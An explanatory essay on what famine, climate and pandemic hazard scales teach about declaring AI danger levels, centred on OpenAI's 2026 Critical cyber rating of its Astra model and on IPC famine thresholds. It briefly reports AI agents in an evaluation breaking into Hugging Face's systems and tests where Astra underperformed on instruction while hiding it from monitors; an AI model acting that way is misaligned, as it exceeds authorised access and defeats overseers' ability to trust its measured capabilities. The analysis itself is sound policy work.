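# What famine, climate and pandemic scales teach about declaring AI danger levels

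## What is a hazard scale, and what does it mean to declare a danger level?

A hazard scale is a published set of ordered levels, or of words with fixed meanings, for stating how dangerous a situation is. It lets people far from a danger compare it with others and judge when to act. Three well-known systems cover hunger, climate change and epidemics. Aid agencies and governments grade hunger on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), or famine scale for short. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the climate panel), which assesses climate research for governments, attaches words with fixed meanings, such as "likely", to its findings. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC).

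Artificial intelligence (AI) has no such public system. The companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves what counts as dangerous and when a model has reached that level. Anyone building a public system for AI could learn a good deal from the famine, climate and pandemic systems, but would first need to recognize that the three serve different purposes.

### Three kinds of system

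Analysts use the famine scale to classify an area, such as a district, as being in one of five phases, which are Minimal, Stressed, Crisis, Emergency and Famine. They compare surveys and reports made by others with a table of reference values for each phase, then agree on the phase that fits best. They can classify an area as being in Famine only if hunger, child malnutrition and deaths all pass fixed thresholds. They can classify present conditions or those expected in a coming period, so they can project a famine where none yet exists. Under IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), the response is decided in a separate process, and a classification does not guarantee action.

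The climate panel uses its fixed words to state how sure its experts are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two measures. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Neither measure grades how bad an outcome would be, so an author could write "likely" of a slight shift in rainfall or of the loss of a city.

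When WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), it is calling for action. The *International Health Regulations (2005)*, as amended in 2024, define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease and that may require a coordinated international response. The definition therefore covers what governments should do as well as the disease itself. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for which the event must, among other things, require rapid, coordinated action across whole governments and societies. However, WHO's recommendations in an emergency are not binding.

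These jobs overlap. A finding of Emergency on the famine scale, for example, implies that people need help soon. But a system that answers one question well can mislead people who use it to answer another. Readers can't tell from a PHEIC how many people will die, or from a famine phase alone how good the evidence was. If an AI company announces that a model is at a "critical" level, a reader could take that as a description of the model, a statement of how sure the company is, or a request for action.

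### Hazard, risk and threshold

The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. An ageing dam above a town is a hazard even while it holds. UNDRR includes technological hazards, such as factory explosions and chemical spills, as well as floods and earthquakes, so a dangerous AI model fits the definition.

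Deciding which features of AI are hazards is harder. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, discusses goal misspecification, where a developer gives a system an objective that only approximates the intended one. Safety researchers generally regard this as a hazard, but it is less clear whether it is one in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming against its makers.

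Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. If a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year and a failure would kill 10,000 people, the risk is one expected death a year. If nobody lives below the dam, the hazard is the same but the risk to life is close to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI risk in the same way. Some developers add to this definition. One company's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also factor in how hard a problem is to detect, and give each hazard a score from 1 to 64.

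Multiplying probability by loss can hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A machine that kills one person every year has the same expected loss as the dam, yet few people would regard the two as the same problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage climate authors to report unlikely extremes as well as the middle of the range, because a rare outcome can matter a great deal if it is very large or irreversible.

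A threshold is the line that separates one level from the next. American aviation regulators, for example, require the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as an example of a risk threshold. The paper contrasts it with the capability thresholds that AI companies have adopted, which are defined by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software.

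Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for the time being because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on. However, people can infer little about how likely harm is from a model crossing a capability threshold. A model that can break into a bank has the same capability whether it is behind strong safeguards or available to anyone with a credit card. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk.

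"Hazard scale" is a slightly loose name because the systems it covers assess different things. Analysts using the famine scale mostly measure harm that people are already suffering. WHO's Director-General judges the risk that a disease will spread further. AI companies measure a potential source of harm, possibly before anyone has been hurt.

### Declaration and trigger

A declaration is a public, official statement that a situation has reached a named level. For example, WHO's Director-General can declare an outbreak a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The International Health Regulations call this act a "determination". A danger can cross a threshold long before anyone declares that it has, because someone must first gather the evidence, judge it, and be willing to publish.

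The Director-General must consider what the affected country reports, the advice of an expert committee and the scientific evidence, and must assess the risk to health, the risk of international spread and the risk of interference with international traffic. Two honest people could weigh these differently, so the facts do not always settle the decision.

A trigger is an action that follows automatically once a level is declared. Koessler and colleagues describe an example from the European Union's AI Act, which classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing "systemic risk" and then places stricter requirements on their providers. Neither the famine scale nor WHO's PHEIC has a trigger that strong. A PHEIC is one of several events that legally allow WHO to share an affected country's reports more widely with other countries, but it does not require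 any government to send money or change its policy.

### Consensus

Official findings about danger usually come from groups rather than single experts. On the famine scale, they come from a working group that usually includes government officials and staff of UN agencies and charities. The national government hosts it where feasible. The global partnership behind the scale has 15 members. The organizations involved can want different things. A government may be reluctant to admit to a famine on its own territory, while an agency that raises money for food aid may raise it more easily after a grave finding. Consensus means that analysts from all of them must agree on one finding, which Global Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification* calls "one single statement".

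This makes the result more legitimate, because a ministry cannot easily dismiss a result that its own analysts helped to write. IPC gives wide acceptance as a main reason for working this way. That is the partnership's view of its own method, so the drawbacks it admits to are perhaps more informative. Consensus takes time, rigid hierarchies can get in the way, and sometimes the analysts fail to agree. The discussion is only one part of a full round of analysis, which usually takes one to three months, not including planning.

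Requiring consensus can also make a group more cautious, because the most reluctant member has something close to a veto and the final wording may be whatever nobody objects to. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn climate authors that groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down a personal judgement before the discussion starts. Without a precaution like this, a group may drop extreme outcomes from its range, and those are the outcomes a warning system most needs to include.

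### False alarms and missed alarms

An institution can declare a danger that does not exist, which is a false alarm, or fail to declare a real one, which is a missed alarm. With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to collect, and a real danger goes undeclared in the meantime.

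Where to strike the balance depends on what each error costs. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed one. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Declaring is then the better choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, the formula favours declaring at any probability above 10%. A body that insists on being 95% sure is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed one. Nobody should apply the formula mechanically, because the harms are hard to measure and it leaves out the option of waiting for more data. But it shows that an evidence standard, meaning the quantity and quality of evidence a body needs before it may declare a level, always depends on a judgment about which mistake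 is worse as well as on science.

Bengio and colleagues call the same tension in AI policy an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. False alarms are also hard to count afterwards, because a correct warning can look false if food or vaccines arrive in time to prevent the disaster.

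### Why AI raises the question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its maker usually runs most of the evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. The maker then compares the results with the capability thresholds in its own safety framework, published rules on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The public generally learns that a model has crossed a threshold when the maker says so. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's Astra model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

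Outsiders also test some models, though often with limited access. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. The famine scale, by contrast, draws on publicly available evidence, and in principle anyone should be able to inspect the underlying data.

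Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four sectors, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies must show that their products meet it, and inspectors check that they do. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mainly govern themselves. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of these practices into law, but that most remained voluntary and there was no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

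At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", as Raman and colleagues quote the text, but that sentence does not specify who should be able to assess this.

### Five design choices

Anyone who sets up a system for declaring danger has to make five choices, whether or not they notice making them.

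1. What to measure. The options include harm already under way, the probability of an outcome, the risk of spread and the capability of a machine. The further the measure lies from actual harm, the earlier a warning can come and the more guesswork it involves.
2. How much evidence is enough. A system can demand more proof for its gravest level, as the famine scale does, or accept less there because delay costs more.
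3. Who decides. It may be a group bound to consensus, a single official who takes advice, or the company whose product is in question.
4. When to speak. A body can wait until the harm is visible, declare on a projection, or speak as soon as it can no longer rule the danger out.
5. What follows. A declaration may carry no obligations, bring non-binding advice, or trigger duties that somebody can enforce. This choice affects the other four, since people who stand to lose from a declaration have more reason to dispute the evidence for it when it costs them something.

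## Who declares AI danger levels now, and how?

AI companies still declare most danger levels themselves, but government testers have begun to publish their own findings, and laws in the European Union, California and New York cover parts of the process. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the second half of 2026 is a useful case because Astra was the first model the company placed at its highest level.

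### Company thresholds

OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The April 2025 revision covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

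In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI repeated when it announced Astra's rating. The first is that the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers do not yet know about. The second is that the model, given only a broad goal, can plan a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

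This definition has no numbers, so somebody at OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a system's defences must be before it counts as "hardened". Analysts using the famine scale, by contrast, compare their surveys with fixed values.

The High level is easier to reach. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says it covers, for example, models that can develop working remote attacks from unknown flaws. On one kind of hacking exercise, a model scored 27% in August 2025 and another scored 76% that November, and OpenAI chose to plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

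Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to prevent it. The levels cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as well as the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control. DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

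Before a 2026 revision, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability threshold with a set of required protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 protections. An ASL number therefore describes the safeguards around a model, much as a biosafety level describes the precautions in a laboratory.

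These levels are hard to compare across companies. DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks concerns how much a model helps attackers, while OpenAI's Critical level concerns what a model can do without a person guiding it. A model could reach the first and fall well short of the second. At all three companies, though, insiders make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

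### 7 August 2026: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI first publicly discussed Astra's level in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. The company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on assessments by unnamed experts, but published no scores.

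A company might be unable to rule something out when it thinks the probability is 5% or 60%, and OpenAI didn't specify a figure. But it did commit to acting before it was sure.

OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

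Outsiders could check almost none of this on the day OpenAI published its conclusion. They had the conclusion, a description of the steps OpenAI was taking, and a promise that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model. To its credit, the company published within a day of reaching the conclusion, before the public could use the model. Companies do not, by default, disclose problems they find in unreleased products this way.

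### 18 August: slowing down

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had paused. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which required computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used. If staff received a top-priority alert and could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, the company expected them to pause the activity.

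The company attributed its slowdown to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the pause followed from the danger level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development once a model reached Critical, and reported that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Yet in its September announcement, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems, so the incident alone might have been enough to cause the pause.

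Press coverage can also make a cautious statement sound definite. On 18 August, OpenAI said that Astra *may* meet the Critical threshold. Fortune reported the same day that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, which OpenAI did not say until September.

The August post came with no new test results, and only people with access to OpenAI's computing clusters could confirm which training runs had stopped. The company promised a technical report on what it had learned from the incident.

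### 1 September: the designation

OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The evidence that OpenAI described had three main parts.

1. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it gave little weight to the perfect score.
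2. The company then built its own test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
3. Experts set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI named no outside organization that had tested these capabilities. It was reporting the two flaws found in its own benchmark to the software's maintainers, who can presumably tell whether a reported flaw is real. But they would not have been able to judge whether a model had met the whole definition.

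In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough to release the model. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. By the time outsiders learned that a model had reached the highest level, the company had finished most of its response and was preparing to sell access. The main change for users was that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a small group of testers. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

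### 3 September: the system card

Two days later OpenAI released the model and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on how the company tested the model and what it found. The card gave outsiders much more to examine. For example, it explains that in the expert-led tests, staff supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took up to 12 hours to break into the operating system.

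Readers still could not repeat these tests, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks. It did so because some systems might still be vulnerable, which is a good reason and will apply to almost any serious finding about cyber capability. The card also contained only a summary of the internal safeguards report that the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership relied on when they approved the release.

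The card did include results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular, which published its own account in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular gave Astra challenges on real software and hardware, without planting any flaws for it to find. Astra solved 86 of 226, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Irregular also ran ten simulated multi-stage operations, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them.

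Irregular concluded that people could use Astra to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did attack a common browser, but the test ran without a layer of protection that ordinary users would have had. OpenAI's own experts reported a complete attack on a browser, so the strongest evidence for the rating came from inside the company.

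The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, also contributed to the card's material on how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning. AISI noted that it had limited time for the work. The card contains no AISI judgement on whether Astra had reached Critical.

No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed the rating before OpenAI released the model. Irregular's results showed a sharp rise in capability, which is consistent with Critical, but they did not meet the central part of the definition, which concerns hardened targets.

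OpenAI also decided which levels Astra had *not* reached, and outsiders have even less evidence for judging those decisions. The company placed Astra below High for AI self-improvement, partly because it solved 78% of a set of research debugging problems, which was below the company's indicative threshold. A finding like this assumes that the model tried its best. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide that it was doing so, the company's monitors often missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it held back in the real ones. But they do make a low score weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can't fake a working attack.

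### 1 December: a government test

Almost three months after the release, the British government published the first test by a public body that bore directly on the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an exercise on Zero Energy, the hardest of a series of simulated company networks that AISI had built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI described the results as a sign of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026.

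According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. A model therefore had to find its own route through a defended system, which is close to the second of OpenAI's two conditions. The result is evidence for the rating even though Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets, because a model needs to meet only one condition and an attacker may need to defeat only a few of a company network's many parts.

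The test had limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. Thesis9 (2026) added in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* that a setup error had given the model a head start and that no security team was defending the network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable because the Critical level concerns what the model can do. The lack of defenders matters more if the aim is to predict what would happen to a real company.

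AISI's finding led to public advice but did not change Astra's level or place new duties on OpenAI. NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organization. Constantin reported that the agency wanted organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

Public testers sometimes compare models with one another instead of judging them against a company's levels. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, does this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI also jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which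 covered a model that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download. Comparisons like these show how far one model is behind another, but to learn whether a model is dangerous, readers would also need to know whether the older model was dangerous.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Before OpenAI did, Anthropic acted on a threshold that it was unsure a model had crossed. It activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

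Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people drew up plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. British and American government institutes tested the model before its release, but under Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on the level. The new protections included filters that block dangerous conversations in real time and more than 100 security controls, many of them meant to prevent theft of the model.

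The case resembles OpenAI's statement of 7 August 2026, since both companies acted because they could not rule out a danger. Anthropic released its model the day it acted, with the stronger protections in place, and left the threshold question open, while OpenAI held its model back and reached a firm finding 25 days later.

Precautionary ratings have a clear advantage because they put safeguards in place before a danger is proven. If the model had turned out to be harmless, Anthropic's extra protections would have burdened the company, but far less than a missed alarm about weapons could have harmed other people.

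The drawback is that readers may mistake a precaution for a finding. In the summary of the Astra system card, OpenAI stated that the model reaches High for biological and chemical capability, and gave its Critical rating for cybersecurity in the same sentence. Later in the card, OpenAI explained that it was treating Astra as High as a precaution, because the model had passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests. Two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, and laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. The two ratings look alike in the summary, although the evidence behind them is quite different.

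### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority the power to declare a danger level. It defines a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed to belong in the category if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

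The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, using criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and it must give its reasons. The Commission decides whether to act on the alert.

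Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to define their own tiers of risk and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model. Officials may therefore know much more than the public.

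But the European category is broad. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed 10^25 operations in 2023, and it was far less capable than Astra of attacking computer systems. A designation identifies a model as one of the most advanced but does not grade how dangerous it is within that group.

California instead lets developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

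When developers covered by California's law release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for each violation, including for breaking its own safety framework or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore set its own danger threshold, but may be penalized for ignoring it.

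New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. The agreed version relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required somebody to judge what was unreasonable. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

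### Public determinations and company statements

OpenAI itself issued the statements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September 2026, and Anthropic itself activated ASL-3. Companies also write the disclosures that California requires and New York soon will, although the law now punishes some false ones. Irregular's report came from a private firm that worked with OpenAI.

AISI's December report was a public finding but not a legal determination. AISI has no power to assign a level to a model, and its test measured whether models could break into a simulated network. Only a designation by the European Commission is a public determination. It would record that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, but would not show whether the model had reached a level such as Critical.

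## How does the famine scale decide that a famine is under way?

Analysts can classify an area as being in Famine only if at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 are dying each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Someone still has to decide which surveys to trust, what to do when they disagree, and whether to classify the area as being in Famine when nobody has been able to count the dead.

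### From surveys to a phase

The national working group starts with evidence that others have gathered, such as household surveys, food prices and clinic records, and grades each item on how sound the method was and how recent the data are. Under the IPC's technical manual, a telephone survey counts as sound if it reached at least 150 households in a place where more than 75% of households own a working phone. A survey of 90 households where 60% have phones can still go into the analysis, but with a lower grade.

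The analysts then compare this evidence with the reference table. Some measures have a cut-off for each phase. One of them is the Household Hunger Scale, which records how badly a household has run short of food over the past 30 days. Other measures, such as the price of maize or the state of the roads, have no global cut-off, so the analysts work out what they mean locally.

The measures often disagree, and the manual contains no formula for combining them, so the analysts discuss which evidence is most convincing and write down their reasons, including the evidence against their conclusion. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44% of households had a "poor" score for food consumption, which alone would have put the area in at least Emergency. But the analysts knew that 13% had poor scores even in a normal year, and that a daily diet of cereals and vegetables, which is traditional there in the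 lean season, is scored as poor. Fewer than 10% of households had resorted to the most desperate ways of coping, such as selling land. The analysts settled on Crisis, one phase below Emergency.

This approach keeps a single misleading indicator from deciding the result, but it also means that two competent teams could choose different phases from the same evidence.

IPC assigns an area the most severe phase that affects at least 20% of its people, counting those in worse phases. If 8% of a district's people are in Phase 5 and another 15% are in Phase 4, then 23% are in Phase 4 or worse, and the district is classified as Phase 4 (Emergency). The 8% are as hungry as people in a famine, but the district's colour on the map does not show this. IPC therefore uses a separate word, "Catastrophe", for households in Phase 5 and keeps "Famine" for areas.

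Analysts can decide at the start that, if they cannot agree, they will go with the majority and record the minority's view. If the dispute is over Phase 4 or 5, they can also ask for an outside review. A reluctant ministry therefore has less power to block the most serious findings than the word "consensus" implies.

### The three Famine thresholds

To be classified as in Famine, a district must meet the 20% rule and also pass the thresholds for malnutrition and deaths. Unless it passes both thresholds, it stays in Emergency, even if half its households are in Catastrophe.

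To measure acute malnutrition, survey teams compare each child's weight with the standard for a child of the same height. They count a child as acutely malnourished if the child's weight is more than two standard deviations below that standard, or if the child has swelling caused by malnutrition. Where nobody can weigh and measure children properly, health workers wrap a tape around the upper arm instead and count children whose arm measures less than 125 millimetres. Because the two methods pick out different children and usually give different totals, the manual sets a different cut-off for the arm measure, at 15% of children.

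The death rate excludes people killed by violence or accidents. In a district of 100,000 people, the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day means 20 deaths every day. At that rate, about 7% of the population would die in a year. Analysts can sometimes use the death rate of children under five instead, for which the threshold is four per 10,000 a day.

### Solid and reasonable evidence

A finding of Famine comes with one of two evidence grades. A fact sheet by IPC (2024) defines them as follows.

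- Famine with solid evidence requires clear and compelling evidence on all three measures.
- Famine with reasonable evidence requires clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds. Analysts must also reasonably judge, from the broader evidence, that it has *likely* passed the third.

Until 2022, the IPC called the lower grade "Famine Likely". Under both names, an area is in Phase 5 and requires the same immediate, large-scale response. The grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the famine. The name of the finding therefore includes how strong the evidence is, unlike in OpenAI's summary of its ratings for Astra.

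Under the 2021 manual, only weight-for-height data or swelling could support the higher grade. A team with only arm measurements can reach the lower grade if it also considers how arm measurements relate to weight-for-height in that area and has evidence on the immediate causes of malnutrition.

### The review

A working group cannot publish a finding of Famine on its own. Specialists who took no part in the analysis first check whether the group followed the rules. The Famine Review Committee, four to six independent experts in food security and nutrition, then examines the evidence and decides whether the finding is plausible. The process usually takes two to three weeks, according to *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), an IPC partner. The working group can adjust its analysis in response to the review, and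 IPC publishes the committee's report alongside the analysis.

The committee usually does not find a famine. World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* lists 20 cases that the committee considered up to the end of 2024. Five ended in a finding of famine. Two of those were based on reasonable evidence, and one, in north-eastern Nigeria, was retrospective. The other 15 received lesser labels, such as a projection or a "risk of famine".

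The IPC says that it only classifies famines and that governments or international agencies declare them. Few people outside the partnership seem to make this distinction. Israel's government, for example, described the committee's 2025 report on Gaza as a declaration. The report was an official, public document that named a level, so it was a declaration in any ordinary sense.

### An invented district

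Suppose an invented district called Tamsa has 120,000 people and fighting has cut it off for months. A survey team gets in and visits 30 randomly chosen villages. It finds that 26% of households have an extreme lack of food and 34% of young children are acutely malnourished, measured by weight for height. Shelling forces the team to leave before it can ask families about deaths.

Tamsa has passed two thresholds on good evidence. For Tamsa, the third is at least 24 deaths a day from hunger and disease. What the analysts may publish depends on what else they can learn about deaths.

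| Evidence on deaths in Tamsa | Finding open to the analysts |
| --- | --- |
| A later survey shows 2.3 deaths per 10,000 a day | Famine with solid evidence |
| No survey, but fresh graves, clinic records and a measles outbreak suggest a rate of 2 or more | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| No survey, and the other evidence suggests a rate of about 1 that will soon pass 2 | Emergency now, with a projection of Famine |
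| No survey, and nothing else that supports a judgement | Emergency, with 26% of households in Catastrophe |
| A later survey shows a stable rate of 1.2 | Emergency, with 26% of households in Catastrophe |

The committee would have to approve any finding or projection of Famine in the table before IPC published it.

Missing data do not rule out a declaration, but the analysts still need some positive reason to think that 24 people a day are dying, not just a lack of evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's statement of 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra would therefore fall short of even the lower grade.

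Suppose the team also had to leave before it could measure any children. Tamsa would then have clear evidence on only one threshold, so the analysts could not assign either grade in the ordinary way. In extreme cases, the 2021 manual allows the committee and the working group to assign the lower grade together on a substantial body of weaker evidence. But the committee does not have to do so, and in 2025 it had to deal with a place much like Tamsa.

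### Gaza, August 2025

By the summer of 2025, Israel and Hamas had been at war in the Gaza Strip for almost two years. The committee had reviewed the territory four times and had warned of famine, but had never found that one was under way.

A team from several agencies met from 30 July to 4 August and could not agree on two of the four areas it analysed, so IPC called in the committee. IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), published on 22 August, set out these results for the period from 1 July to 15 August:

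| Governorate | Households in Catastrophe | Child malnutrition | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little evidence | None |
| Gaza | 30% | Famine level | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | Two levels lower | Emergency |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Two levels lower | Emergency |

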